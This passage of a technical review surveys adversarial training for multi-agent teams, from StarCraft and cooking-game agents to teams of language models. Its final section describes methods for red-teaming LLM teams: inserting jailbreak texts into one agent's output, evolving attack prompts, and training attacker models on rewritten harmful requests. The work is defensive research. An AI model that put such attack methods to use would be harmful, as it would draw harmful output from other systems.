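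On 3m, the same four forced actions do far more damage when they hit one Marine and then another over consecutive steps. On 3s_vs_3z, the Wolfpack attack is weaker than EGA, so attacking the helpers is evidently not always the best use of a limited number of actions.

The choice of victims and steps contributes something, because the version that picked follow-up victims and steps at random hit the same number of agents as the full attack and still trained weaker teams on 8m and MMM. The missing comparison is with a ROMANCE team trained with a budget of 20 or 50 forced actions. A larger budget might close part of the gap, since Yuan and colleagues' team improved by 13 points on 2s3z when they raised its training budget from six actions to nine.

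More attacks do not always make a team more robust. Lee and colleagues varied the number of Wolfpack attacks per battle from one to four. On 8m, two attacks produced the most robust team, and learning got worse with many more. On MMM, which has ten units, four attacks worked best. On both maps, a follow-up phase longer or shorter than three steps produced worse teams.

Lee and colleagues tuned the number of attacks, their length, the number of follow-up victims and the temperature by testing against the same kind of Wolfpack attack that they used in the final comparison. They left the other methods at their published settings, which appears to be another imbalance in the comparison.

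In a large study of robustness, Li and colleagues found that one set of better hyperparameters alone raised the robustness of existing robust methods by 66% on average. They used different learning algorithms and tasks, mostly robot and network control. Tuning is unlikely to explain a 30-point lead on StarCraft maps, but it could easily account for the six-point gap between WALL and ROMANCE under EGA.

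### Why plain QMIX did better than in the ROMANCE paper

On 2s3z, plain QMIX won 54.0% of battles against EGA attackers in Lee and colleagues' tests but 26.7% in Yuan and colleagues' tests. On every map, its win rate was 27 to 48 percentage points higher in Lee and colleagues' tests. Neither paper explains the difference.

The attack budget does not explain the difference between the two papers' results. Both used a budget of eight on 2s3z, and their ways of counting attacks agree when the attacker hits one agent at a time. On 1c3s5z, Lee and colleagues allowed eight attacks and Yuan and colleagues six, yet plain QMIX won 83.0% of games in Lee and colleagues' tests and 35.2% in Yuan and colleagues'.

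The later paper's plain team did better against learned attackers than the earlier paper's, but only a little of that is because it was stronger overall. Without attacks, it won 98.0% of battles on 2s3z, compared with 92.8% for the earlier team, but under random attacks the two were almost equal, at 80.4% and 78.8%.

The most likely explanation is that those attackers were less well adapted to plain QMIX. ROMANCE's own win rates hardly changed between the two papers on five of the six maps, so the later attackers were not weaker in general. Lee and colleagues drew their test attackers at random from the archive that ROMANCE's procedure builds. If that archive came from a normal ROMANCE run, its attackers had learned to beat teams already hardened against attack, and they may have missed weaknesses found only in teams without that training. If Yuan and colleagues instead evolved their attackers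 against plain QMIX, as their released code allows, those attackers would have found such weaknesses. Neither paper settles this, so the explanation remains a conjecture. In any case, the higher score is not evidence that plain QMIX is more robust than people had thought.

### ROMANCE and WALL under other attacks

In 2026, Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, tested ROMANCE against attackers from outside both research groups. Their own attack, AdapAM, cannot force actions or look inside the team's networks. It can only watch what the agents observe and do, and then change what one agent observes at each step:

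1. Before the attack, AdapAM trains a *proxy* for each agent, a network that imitates the agent's choices.
2. A learned policy looks at the state and picks a victim, then picks the action that the victim should take. Its reward is the negative of the team's.
3. AdapAM searches for a small change to the victim's observation that makes the proxy choose that action.
4. The real agent receives the altered observation and usually makes the same mistake as its proxy.

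Unlike ROMANCE's attackers, this policy learns the harmful action instead of taking the victim's lowest-rated one. Chen and colleagues also tested an older attack that takes direct control of one fixed agent for the whole battle. The table gives win rates on four SMAC maps, the last two of which have much larger teams:

| Map | Team | No attack | AdapAM | One agent under control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
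| 1c3s5z | Plain QMIX | 100 | 0 | 17 |
| 1c3s5z | ROMANCE | 91 | 0 | 19 |
| 8m | Plain QMIX | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| 8m | ROMANCE | 94 | 0 | 22 |
| bane_vs_bane | Plain QMIX | 100 | 22 | 36 |
| bane_vs_bane | ROMANCE | 90 | 24 | 33 |
| 27m_vs_30m | Plain QMIX | 94 | 28 | 39 |
| 27m_vs_30m | ROMANCE | 84 | 29 | 37 |

ROMANCE's training made practically no difference under either attack, and it lowered the team's performance by six to ten points when there was no attack. AdapAM likewise cut the ROMANCE team's win rate from above 90% to zero on two scenarios from a football simulation.

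The conditions were much harsher than those ROMANCE trains for, because the attacks came at every step of the battle, whereas ROMANCE's attackers have to stop after a handful of actions. Chen and colleagues also tried attacking only 15% to 50% of the steps, but they report those results only for plain QMIX teams. Their table shows that ROMANCE does not prepare a team for a permanently compromised member, but not whether it would help against a few altered observations per battle.

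The direct-control column is more surprising, because ROMANCE teams do train against attacks that force one agent's action. But a team that has learned to wait for a victim to recover may be no better off when the victim never recovers. RADAR's teams instead trained against saboteurs that stayed until the end of the episode.

The AdapAM results fit a broader finding by Li and colleagues that policies robust to disturbed actions could still fail when observations were disturbed. WALL also trains only against forced actions, and Chen and colleagues did not test it.

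Lee's group has since moved on to such attacks. Its 2026 method, IBAL, cuts two groups of agents off from each other, partly by hiding them from each other's view. It estimates how much information each number in an agent's observation gives about the other group's actions, and sets the most informative ones to zero. In one battle with eight units, it set 35 numbers to zero, mostly those giving the positions and condition of a unit's seven teammates.

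A team trained under Wolfpack attacks learns to replace helpers who suddenly act wrongly, but it has not faced attacks that hide its members from one another. Lee and colleagues report that IBAL's teams are more robust than those of earlier methods, including WALL, though the same group built both IBAL and WALL.

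## Rational policy gradient: attackers that may not simply sabotage

ROMANCE and WALL limit how often an attacker may force an action, but the action can be senseless. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, limit the kind of attack instead. Their attacker replaces one player for the whole game and may do harm at every step, but only by playing in a way that would be sensible with some partner. Their main aim was to train agents that cope with unfamiliar partners, not to defend against intruders.

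### Why plain sabotage teaches nothing

One of their small games shows the problem. Two players share a reward. The learner, the player that training should make robust, picks a row, and the attacker picks a column:

| Learner's action | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An attacker that tries to minimise the learner's reward always plays E. The learner then gets −1 whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer either row and learns nothing. Lauffer and colleagues call this *self-sabotage*, because the attacker's training objective makes it act against its own interest in the underlying game, where it also gets −1.

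Without column E, the attacker would be useful. It would answer A with D, and the learner could respond by playing B more often. If the learner plays each row half the time, it earns 0.5 on average against either C or D.

### The rationality condition

Let Oᵢ be the objective that training gives agent i, such as making the learner's reward as low as possible. Lauffer and colleagues add one condition to it:

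max over πᵢ of Oᵢ(π₁, …, πₘ), provided that πᵢ ∈ BR(π′₋ᵢ) for some partner policy π′₋ᵢ

BR(π′₋ᵢ) is the set of best responses to π′₋ᵢ, which can be an imaginary partner that the attacker never meets. In the small game, C is a best response to A and D is a best response to B. E is not a best response to anything, since it gives a reward of −1 while C and D never give less than 0. The attacker can still cut the reward of a learner that always plays A from 1 to 0, but no lower.

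In a zero-sum game the condition changes nothing, because the reply that hurts the opponent most is also the attacker's best response.

The condition doesn't prevent cycling either, and the small game can go round from A to D, B, C and back to A.

### Manipulators

Checking whether a neural network is a best response to some partner would be very hard, so *rational policy gradient* (RPG) builds this condition into the training. The attacker trains only to score well with a partner called its *manipulator*, which receives the harmful objective. The manipulator can't act in the real game, so it can do harm only by changing what the attacker learns. After training, Lauffer and colleagues discard the manipulators.

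The small game is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the learner plays A 80% of the time. The attacker plays C with probability q and otherwise D, and the manipulator takes the learner's seat and plays A with probability m. The attacker's average reward with the manipulator is qm + (1 − q)(1 − m), which rises by 2m − 1 for each unit of q. A training step of size α therefore changes q to

q′ = q + α(2m − 1)

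Against this updated attacker, the real learner gets a reward of 0.8q′ + 0.2(1 − q′) = 0.2 + 0.6q′. Raising m by one unit raises q′ by 2α and therefore raises the learner's reward by 0.6 · 2α = 1.2α. The manipulator is trained to lower that reward, so it reduces m and plays B more often. The attacker then learns to play D, the rational choice that hurts this learner most. No manipulator could teach it to play E, because E gives the attacker a reward of −1 with every partner.

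For neural networks with parameters θ, the same two updates are

θᵢ′ = θᵢ + ∇U(θᵢ, θᴹ) for the attacker, where U is its reward with the manipulator

θᴹ ← θᴹ + ∇Oᵢ(θ₁′, …, θₘ′) for the manipulator, with the gradient taken with respect to θᴹ

The second gradient passes through the attacker's own learning step. Researchers call this technique *opponent shaping*. One full update goes like this:

1. Copy the attacker and the learner, and let the copies take N training steps, in which the attacker's copy plays with the manipulator.
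2. Let the updated copies play each other and measure the harmful objective.
3. Trace the gradient of that objective back through the N steps and update the manipulator.
4. Throw the copies away and give the real attacker one training step with the manipulator.

In practice, Lauffer and colleagues estimate the gradients from sampled games. The usual reinforcement learning loss gives correct first derivatives only, so it would omit the manipulator's influence on the attacker's learning. They instead use Loaded DiCE, a loss that preserves this influence.

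The manipulator could still steer the attacker towards situations so unlike the real game that it plays badly there by accident. To prevent this, Lauffer and colleagues also train the attacker with its real partner, which they call *partner-play*. In the larger games, partner-play has a weight of 0.1 to 0.15. Too much of it removes the manipulator's influence altogether.

Looking further ahead also helped against cycling. In the small game, a large enough N made training settle on the even mix of A and B. Lauffer and colleagues explain that the manipulator can then account for how the learner would respond to a change. In rock-paper-scissors, the two sides kept oscillating until N exceeded about 8. This remedy differs from an archive or a population, but the evidence for it comes only from these tiny games.

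The method takes a lot of compute. Training two agents against each other for diversity took about twice as long as ordinary training, and adding the manipulators tripled that time. The gradients are also noisy, so training needs large batches.

### Adversarial training with rational attackers

The rational version of adversarial training, AT-RPG, has three parts, where π_att is the attacker's policy and π_learn the learner's:

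- manipulator: min over πᴹ of U(π_att, π_learn)
- learner: max over π_learn of U(π_att, π_learn)
- attacker: π_att ∈ BR(πᴹ)

The learner has no manipulator, because it already maximises its own reward.

Lauffer and colleagues compared AT-RPG with ordinary adversarial training in STORM, a grid world where two agents pick up red and green coins. When the agents interact, the game draws one coin from each agent's collection, and both earn 1 if the colours match. In the version they used, neither agent could see where the other was.

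They froze the finished learners and trained three kinds of attacker against them. The plain attacker minimises the reward with no further condition. The rational attacker does the same through a manipulator. The *regret* attacker also has a manipulator, but its objective is the gap between what another partner earns with the attacker and what the learner earns with it. It therefore looks for behaviour that someone else could handle well. The idea comes from PAIRED, an earlier method for designing training environments. The table gives the learner's average reward:

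| Learner's training | At end of training | Plain attacker | Rational attacker | Regret attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AT-RPG | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| PAIRED | 0.13 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| PAIRED-RPG | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Under ordinary adversarial training, the attacker collected no coins, so the learner earned nothing whatever it did and never learned to play with anyone. With the rationality condition, the learner earned 0.72 against the regret attacker, compared with 0.16 for a self-play agent.

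The rational attacker's column is much less informative. That attacker barely hurt the self-play agent, although the regret attacker exposed a serious weakness in it. AT-RPG's learner also did better against both new attackers than it had against its own attacker at the end of training, so the new attackers may not have been the strongest possible.

The rational attacker has had some success in the *cramped room* kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, where a pair of agents trained together earned a reward of 240. A plain attacker just stood in front of the plate dispenser. A rational attacker's partner always tried to pass clockwise, so the attacker moved counterclockwise. The two cooks blocked each other and the reward fell to 4.6, although either direction works if both use it. In an earlier version of the paper, Lauffer and colleagues reported that the search found such a weakness in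 only two of five runs.

### Diversity through cross-play

The same problem affects methods that try to produce a varied set of cooperative agents. Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, count the absence of sabotage among the marks of a reasonable policy. In *adversarial diversity*, each policy should score well with a copy of itself (*self-play*) and badly with the others (*cross-play*), on the theory that agents which can't work together must have learned different conventions. The rational version, AD-RPG, trains one manipulator for each of m policies:

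max over π₁ᴹ, …, πₘᴹ of Σᵢ [ U(πᵢ, πᵢ) − (λ/(m − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} U(πᵢ, πⱼ) ], with πᵢ ∈ BR(πᵢᴹ) for every i

λ is the weight of the cross-play penalty, and the experiments used λ = 0.25. A second small game shows what goes wrong without the condition:

| | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Two honest conventions are A with C and B with F. Each earns 1 in self-play and 0 in cross-play, so with λ = 0.25 each scores 1 − 0.25 · 0 = 1 on the objective. If the pairs switch to A with D and B with E, self-play falls to 0.9 and cross-play to −1, so each scores 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15. The switch raises the score for any λ above 0.1. D is worse than C against both A and B, and E is worse than F, so neither is ever a best response and the rationality condition rules both out.

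Earlier work explained the sabotage differently. According to *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), agents learn to recognise cross-play, for instance by using an opening move as a handshake, and then deliberately sabotage the game. Its method, CoMeDi, mixes self-play and cross-play in training so that any observation is equally likely to come from either. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) extends this remedy by simulating mixed play from every state the agents reach, and reports much less sabotage than with LIPO, an older diversity method. Lauffer and colleagues reply that the game above has only one observation, so agents cannot recognise cross-play, yet sabotage is still rewarded.

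Their own test in *cramped room* gave these average rewards:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| AD-RPG | 240 | 240 |

The first two look far more diverse, but in cross-play their agents were blocking the plate dispenser. AD-RPG found no diversity, and Lauffer and colleagues think this is correct for such a simple kitchen. The objective is higher for saboteurs (240 − 0.25 · 1.25 ≈ 239.7) than for compatible agents (240 − 0.25 · 240 = 180), so only the rationality condition kept AD-RPG from sabotage.

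In STORM, where real alternative strategies exist, AD-RPG's two policies learned to prefer different colours. When paired, each first picked up its own colour and then a matching coin, which earned them part of the reward. CoMeDi drove the cross-play reward to zero. Lauffer and colleagues then added a penalty of 0.1 per step for both agents to the top-left square, and CoMeDi's agents stood on it in cross-play.

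They also used AD-RPG to train for robustness. They trained five populations of two policies, then had agents from separate runs play 1,000 games per pairing. In four Overcooked kitchens, AD-RPG's agents worked better with partners from other AD-RPG runs than agents trained with self-play or ordinary adversarial diversity did with partners from other runs of their own method. In two simplified versions of the card game Hanabi, AD-RPG's agents did about as well as the others or better. But in the STORM test under attack, AD-RPG's learner earned 0.25 against the regret attacker, compared with 0.72 for AT-RPG's. Learning to work with a range of ordinary partners evidently did not prepare it for a partner chosen to exploit it.

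### A hostile teammate need not be rational

An intruder that has taken over an agent has no reason to care about the team's reward. If its goal is to lower that reward, sabotage is rational. The condition is based on the team's reward, so it excludes the attacks such an intruder would choose.

Another of Lauffer and colleagues' games shows what this can cost:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
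| B | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

E is the attacker's best column whatever the learner does, so a rational attacker always plays E and the learner always gets 1. The learner may then settle on A, and a hostile partner could hold it to 0 by playing D. A learner that had trained against C and D could mix A and B evenly and guarantee itself at least 0.45. In this game, the rationality condition rules out C and D, the attacks worth training against. Ordinary adversarial training also has trouble with this game, because its attacker oscillates between C and D.

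Lauffer and colleagues don't answer this objection directly. They justify the condition by arguing that sabotage leaves the learner with no useful response. They are right about STORM, where every learner in the table scored 0 against the plain attacker, even those trained against rational attackers, because nobody can match coins with a partner that has none. But the argument depends on the game having two players who need each other. A team of ten StarCraft units can still win after losing one to sabotage, and RADAR's teams learned to manage with several saboteurs. All the RPG experiments had two players, so they don't show whether rational attackers would help a larger team against a member that means harm.

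Taken literally, the condition also allows sabotage that it is meant to exclude. If a partner in STORM never picks up a coin, the reward is zero whatever the other agent does, so every policy is a best response to that partner, including never picking up a coin. RPG's training makes this unlikely, because the attacker learns nothing from a manipulator that collects no coins, while partner-play rewards the attacker for scoring. But Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that RPG converges to rational strategies.

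*ROTATE* (2025), a method for training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates, identifies another gap. A teammate can be a best response to one partner and still sabotage the game in situations that this partner never brings about. A cook might work smoothly with clockwise partners and stand still whenever someone comes the other way. *ROTATE* instead requires that, from each state, the best possible partner for the teammate could still do well. A teammate can meet this condition without being a best response to any partner. When a teammate does meet it, a low score for the learner is welcome, because it means the teammate has a convention the learner doesn't yet know.

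## Learned free-riders: one attacker, a population or a league

Rational policy gradient needs manipulators to keep its attackers from sabotaging the game for no gain. A selfish attacker needs no manipulator, because sabotaging the game would reduce its own reward. In *Learning to Contest*, the independent researcher Can Savcı trains teams against such attackers, called *defectors* or free-riders. Using the same team design throughout, Savcı finds no measurable difference between training against a single learned defector, a population of them and a growing store of past defectors.

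### Sharing a resource that collisions destroy

Six agents play for 100 steps. Each step offers one unit of a resource, and every agent either claims it or yields. If m agents claim, each of them receives

g(m) = 1 if m = 1, and g(m) = (1 − c)/m if m ≥ 2

If nobody claims, the whole unit goes to the agent that has collected the least so far. A collision destroys a fraction c of the unit, where c is between 0 and 1.

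A team can share fairly by yielding at every step, because the rule for unclaimed units then divides everything evenly. But a defector that claims at every step against such a team takes all 100 units.

The cooperators can respond by claiming too, which Savcı calls contesting. If the worst-off cooperator yields to a lone defector, it gets 0 and the defector gets 1. If it contests, each gets (1 − c)/2, or 0.25 when c = 0.5. That cooperator therefore does better by contesting whenever c is below 1.

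If all six agents claim at every step, they share evenly but lose a fraction c of the total, so at c = 0.9 only 10 of the 100 units are left. The cooperators should therefore contest only when somebody is defecting, and only as much as they need to. They are not told how many defectors an episode has, which in training is zero, one or two with equal probability.

### Working out who is defecting

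All the cooperators share one policy network, CAN (Cross-Attention Networks). It describes each agent with six numbers: how much the agent has collected, how that compares with the team's average and with the lowest total, whether the agent is the worst-off, how often it has claimed, and how much of the episode has passed.

An attention layer then computes, for each agent, a weighted average of information about all six agents. The weights depend on the agents' descriptions, so an agent that claims suspiciously often can get more weight. The cooperator combines this average with its own description and chooses to claim or yield. Reordering the agents reorders their outputs in the same way, so the network cannot learn that agent 3 is always the free-rider.

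No central allocator decides who gets what, but the agents know far more than those in SMAC because each sees what everyone has collected and how often everyone has claimed.

The cooperators' objective is the average of their totals minus the standard deviation. The average rewards them for winning resources back from a defector, and the deviation penalises them for sharing unevenly among themselves.

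Savcı measures free-riding with the score

ρ = (N · Σ_{i in Def} uᵢ) / (n_def · Σᵢ uᵢ)

where N is the number of agents, Def the set of defectors, n_def their number and uᵢ the amount agent i has collected. It is the defectors' share of everything delivered, divided by their fair share. A lone defector that ends up with 20% of the resource in a team of six has ρ = 6 · 0.2 = 1.2. A score of 1 is fair, and 6 means that it took everything. Since ρ ignores waste, a team that collides at every step gets a perfect 1. Savcı therefore also reports efficiency, the fraction of the resource that reaches anybody.

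### Three ways to supply the defector

The schemes differ only in where the team's opponents come from:

- *Single co-training.* One defector policy learns at the same time as the cooperators.
- *Population co-training.* Four defector policies learn alongside the cooperators, and each episode uses one of them. As in RAP, the rewards do nothing to make the four behave differently.
- *League.* The cooperators train for 1,200 updates against a frozen pool of all earlier defectors. A new defector then trains for 1,000 updates against the frozen cooperators and joins the pool. This happens six times.

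Savcı takes the league from the PSRO method of Lanctot and colleagues but does not describe a table of results for weighting the stored opponents, so this league may be closer to fictitious play. League training gives the cooperators 7,200 updates in total, whereas population training runs for 3,000.

For comparison, Savcı trained another set of teams against a static defector, a script that claims at every step.

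### Testing with a freshly trained best response

To test a finished team, Savcı freezes it and trains a new defector from scratch for 1,500 updates to collect as much as it can. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that the amount of training an exploiter needs is a measure of how strong a player is.

Savcı compared training against one learned defector, four, or a growing pool, using five seeds at two levels of waste. At c = 0.3, all three schemes averaged a ρ of about 1.48. At c = 0.5, they ranged from 1.18 to 1.46, with overlapping confidence intervals. Teams trained against the static defector scored 1.90 and 2.03 at these levels, and up to 2.24 at c = 0.9. Training against a learned defector made a clear difference, but the choice of scheme didn't seem to matter.

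Savcı draws the same conclusion from this comparison, but writes elsewhere in the paper that single co-training is unreliable at low waste and that consistent results require a league, which the averages don't show.

A learned best response can also miss things. Against a poker player that always calls, the exploiter that Timbers and colleagues trained found only 69% of the possible gain, although it found 99% against a player that acts at random. One precaution is to train several exploiters. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) describes a test that trains three with different methods and keeps the strongest. Savcı added the always-claim script as a second test of the league's teams:

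| Team and test | c = 0.3 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.7 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on static defector, tested by fresh learned one | 1.90 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.24 |
| Trained in league, tested by fresh learned one | 1.33 | 1.36 | 1.51 | 1.20 |
| Trained in league, tested by always-claim script | 1.28 | 1.72 | 2.29 | 3.93 |

From c = 0.5 upwards, the crude script takes a larger share than the learned defector, the trained "best response". This doesn't necessarily mean the learned defector was undertrained, because it maximises the amount it collects, while ρ measures its share.

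At c = 0.9, the learned defector gets 20% of the delivered resource at an efficiency of 0.96, so it collects about 19 units. The script gets 65.5% of a much smaller total. It receives a full unit on each step it claims alone, while a contested step delivers only 0.1 units in total to the claimants. To hold the script's share to 65.5%, the cooperators must contest between 88 and 96 of the 100 steps, depending on how many of them join in. The script then gets 9 to 14 units, less than the 16.7 it would receive by cooperating. This is rough arithmetic on averages, and a few runs in which nobody contested would change it, but it suggests that the learned defector was the better response, judged by the attacker's own return.

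The learned defector's behaviour fits this reading. It claimed almost nothing in the first three quarters of the episode, then claimed on 65% of the steps in the last quarter, when little time remained to punish it. Savcı concludes that league training deters defectors but does not make the team immune to them.

The script test also complicates the comparison with static training, because Savcı does not report how the teams trained against the script perform when tested against it. They may well do better than the league's teams, particularly at c = 0.9.

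### Coalitions and larger teams

Teams that train with at most two defectors per episode might fail against more. Savcı therefore trained league teams with up to four defectors among the six agents, and tested them against coalitions that shared one freshly trained policy:

| Defectors in the test | c = 0.3 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.7 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.51 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
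| 3 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A lone free-rider remained the worst case at every level. Defectors in a group leave less for one another to take, but the score's maximum, N/n_def, also falls from 6 with one defector to 2 with three. A ρ of 1.00 does not show whether the agents took turns or all collided.

Team size matters more. When Savcı put the policy trained on six agents into a team of 24, without further training, a lone defector reached a ρ of 8.8 at c = 0.9. In a team of 48, the cooperators hardly contested for about the first 30 steps, because one agent's claims barely change an average over so many agents. When one in six agents in the larger team defected, as in the team of six, the policy did about as well as before or better.

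### Why a population may have added nothing

A defector in this game decides only when to claim, so there may be too few distinct ways of free-riding for four defectors to find more of them than one would. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, link the population size that training needs to the number of cycles in a game, where strategies of similar strength beat one another in a circle. Some games have many cycles, and *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports that a simulated training process on human chess data converged when the population started with at least 50 strategies. In a fighting game studied in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained with a league or with PSRO reached significantly higher ratings than agents that learned independently, although the league also trained for far longer, about 700 million steps.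 Savcı did not count cycles in the sharing game, so its simplicity is only a plausible explanation.

Unlike the team in the guarding game, which must commit in advance, the cooperators can also observe claims as they come and change their behaviour mid-episode. One policy can therefore respond to several kinds of defector, if training included enough variety for it to learn to tell them apart.

That variety need not come from a population of defectors. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents that trained against only one other learning agent had no incentive to learn how to identify an opponent, while training against a diverse pool gave them one. Savcı's teams met zero, one or two defectors under every scheme, so they already had to pay attention to what the others were doing.

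Replacing CAN's attention layer with a plain average over all agents gave an average ρ of 1.78 across the four levels of waste under the same kind of league training, compared with 1.37 for CAN. Part of that gap comes from the simpler network's smaller training budget, since CAN scored 1.57 on that budget. Savcı also applied league training to three earlier methods for training fair teams, and none of them combined high efficiency with a low ρ once c exceeded 0.3.

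The four defectors may also have been near copies of one another, because they had no incentive to differ. ROMANCE's population did clearly better only with four attackers and a term that rewarded them for differing. We can learn little from Savcı's experiment about a population of that kind.

Finally, five seeds may be too few. The league's confidence intervals, which pool 15 runs, imply a standard deviation between single runs of about 0.16 at c = 0.3 and 0.31 at c = 0.5. If the other schemes vary as much, five runs of each would reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.3 and 0.6. That is enough to separate learned defectors from the static one at c = 0.3, where the gap is 0.42. But a team with a ρ of 1.48 can improve by at most 0.48 before it is perfectly fair, so a population could have removed half of the remaining unfairness without the comparison detecting it. Averages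 from small samples can also shift considerably. The league's average at c = 0.3 was about 1.48 in the five-seed comparison and 1.33 over the 15 runs.

LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, ran into the same difficulty with cooperative partners. They trained drones and observers to track targets, either with teammates that learned alongside them or with a rotating set of teammates that used three different learning algorithms. With an unfamiliar teammate, the rotating scheme earned 174.5 on average and the simpler scheme 129.4, with standard deviations of 180 and 154. LeRoy and Kolb conclude that the simpler scheme may generalise just as well, but results this noisy are also consistent with a real 35% advantage for the rotating scheme.

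### Why deterrence does not stop a saboteur

All of these results concern selfish teammates. Savcı's defector is rewarded for collecting units of the resource, so the cooperators can deter it from defecting by threatening to contest those units.

A saboteur like the attackers in RADAR and ROMANCE would have no need to protect its own earnings, so it could claim at every step, as the script does, and let the cooperators destroy the resource by contesting. On the same rough arithmetic for c = 0.9, this would leave the five cooperators with 5 to 7 units in total, compared with about 77 when a learned defector is hiding. A low ρ against a freshly trained selfish defector is therefore not evidence that the cooperators are safe against an intruder.

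Stricter punishment would not help against a saboteur, who would provoke it on purpose. At c = 1, Savcı tried scripted cooperators that watch each agent's claims and retaliate when it claims too often. They held selfish defectors to a ρ of exactly 1.0 without losing efficiency, because the defectors learned not to provoke them.

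## Teams of language models trained against evolving attackers

Savcı's agents learned their sharing game from scratch, whereas agents built on language models start with considerable ability. Developers can assign several to one task, with one analysing the problem, another solving it and a third checking the answer. A hostile member can harm these teams too. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes the robustness of such teams as underdeveloped, and lists a compromised team member as a threat that a single model does not face.

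The attackers in this work mostly try to make the team write harmful content that its models would normally refuse, rather than make it lose a battle. Each agent tends to rely on what its teammates wrote, so one bad message can spread through the team.

### Evo-MARL: a team that learns and attacks that evolve

In *Evo-MARL*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a chain of three agents: an analyst, a solver and a verifier. In each training episode, they picked one agent at random and inserted attacks, texts meant to draw out harmful output, into its response and the response of every later agent in the chain. The agents had to notice the inserted text and discard or correct it.

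All three agents share one network, which learns by *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each one. A response's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A penalty keeps the network close to its starting point.

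The reward depends on the team's final response. A safe response earns 1, a correct one earns another 0.5, and unsafe or incorrect responses lose reward. Without the reward for correctness, a team could score perfectly by refusing every request.

Evo-MARL draws its attacks from a pool of texts. It creates new ones by changing an existing attack at random (mutation) or combining parts of several (crossover). It then tries these variants on the team, measures how often each succeeds, and keeps the successful ones as parents of the next generation. Pan and colleagues do not describe checking how much a new attack differs from those already in the pool, as ROMANCE does for its archive.

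They keep the attackers out of reinforcement learning to avoid a conflict between training objectives. They don't explain the conflict, but in a shared network, an update that rewards harmful text in one role would work against one that punishes it in another. RADAR kept separate sums for its two sides for a similar reason.

They acknowledge that this makes the attackers less able to adapt as the defence improves. Mutation and crossover make changes without any signal of which ones will help, so the pool improves by trial and error. Each evolved attack is also a fixed text, so it cannot respond to what the team has just done, as ROMANCE's attackers can.

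The tests used teams built on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, and compared them with untrained teams of the same models and an untrained 7-billion team. The first three columns give the percentage of attacks that succeeded, as judged by a classifier, so lower is better. The last two give task scores, where higher is better:

| Team | JailBreakV | HarmBench | MultiJail | MATH | Creative Writing |
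|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 22.6 | 69 | 17 | 43 | 8.2 |
| 1.5B, Evo-MARL | 17.4 | 48 | 13 | 48 | 8.6 |
| 3B, untrained | 51.7 | 76 | 43 | 57 | 13.8 |
| 3B, Evo-MARL | 46.5 | 68 | 36 | 60 | 15.2 |
| 7B, untrained | 24.0 | 36 | 44 | 65 | 34.8 |

Training lowered every attack success rate and raised every task score. The largest drop, 21 points on HarmBench, is too big to be sampling noise, but the five-point gain on MATH could be noise, since it amounts to five more correct answers out of 100.

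Pan and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can match or exceed the benefit of a larger model, because their trained 1.5B team was safer than the untrained 7B team on JailBreakV and MultiJail. But the 1.5B team was already safer than the 7B team on both benchmarks before training. On HarmBench, the untrained 7B team was safer than the 1.5B team both before and after the smaller team was trained.

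There is also no comparison with a team trained against a fixed pool of attacks or one trained on the tasks without attacks. The results therefore show that the whole procedure helped, but not that evolving the attacks contributed.

### AdvEvo-MARL: attackers that learn too

The same group's next method, *AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), does train the attackers. Its attackers and defenders are separate language models, which removes the conflict that arises within a shared network.

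The attackers first learn by imitation. The researchers collected 1,000 harmful requests, rewrote them with known attack methods, and had a reasoning model write out the steps that lead from each request to the attack. About 4,000 examples remained after filtering. The attackers and defenders then train together with reinforcement learning. The attackers rewrite attacks from a starting pool, and the defenders solve mathematics problems while resisting the rewritten attacks.

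The defenders here can already do their task and refuse crude attacks, so the attackers need a head start, whereas in the game-playing systems the team needed it. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, found the same when they trained one attacker against one defender. If both started untrained, the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. Skipping the attacker's preparation raised the rate of successful attacks on the finished defender from 4.9% to 7.1% on HarmBench.

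Defenders in AdvEvo-MARL gain or lose 1 point for safety, 1 point for correctness, and a small amount for formatting. In the first half of training, safety has a weight of 1 and correctness has a weight of 0.5. The weights switch in the second half. A correct but unsafe answer therefore scores −0.5 in the first half and +0.5 in the second, not counting formatting.

Each agent's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its own side in the same episode. If two defenders respond safely and earn 1 while the third earns −1, the average is 1/3, so the safe defenders get an advantage of 2/3 and the unsafe one gets −4/3. If all three give in to the attack, each earns the average reward and gets an advantage of zero, so the team learns nothing from its worst failures.

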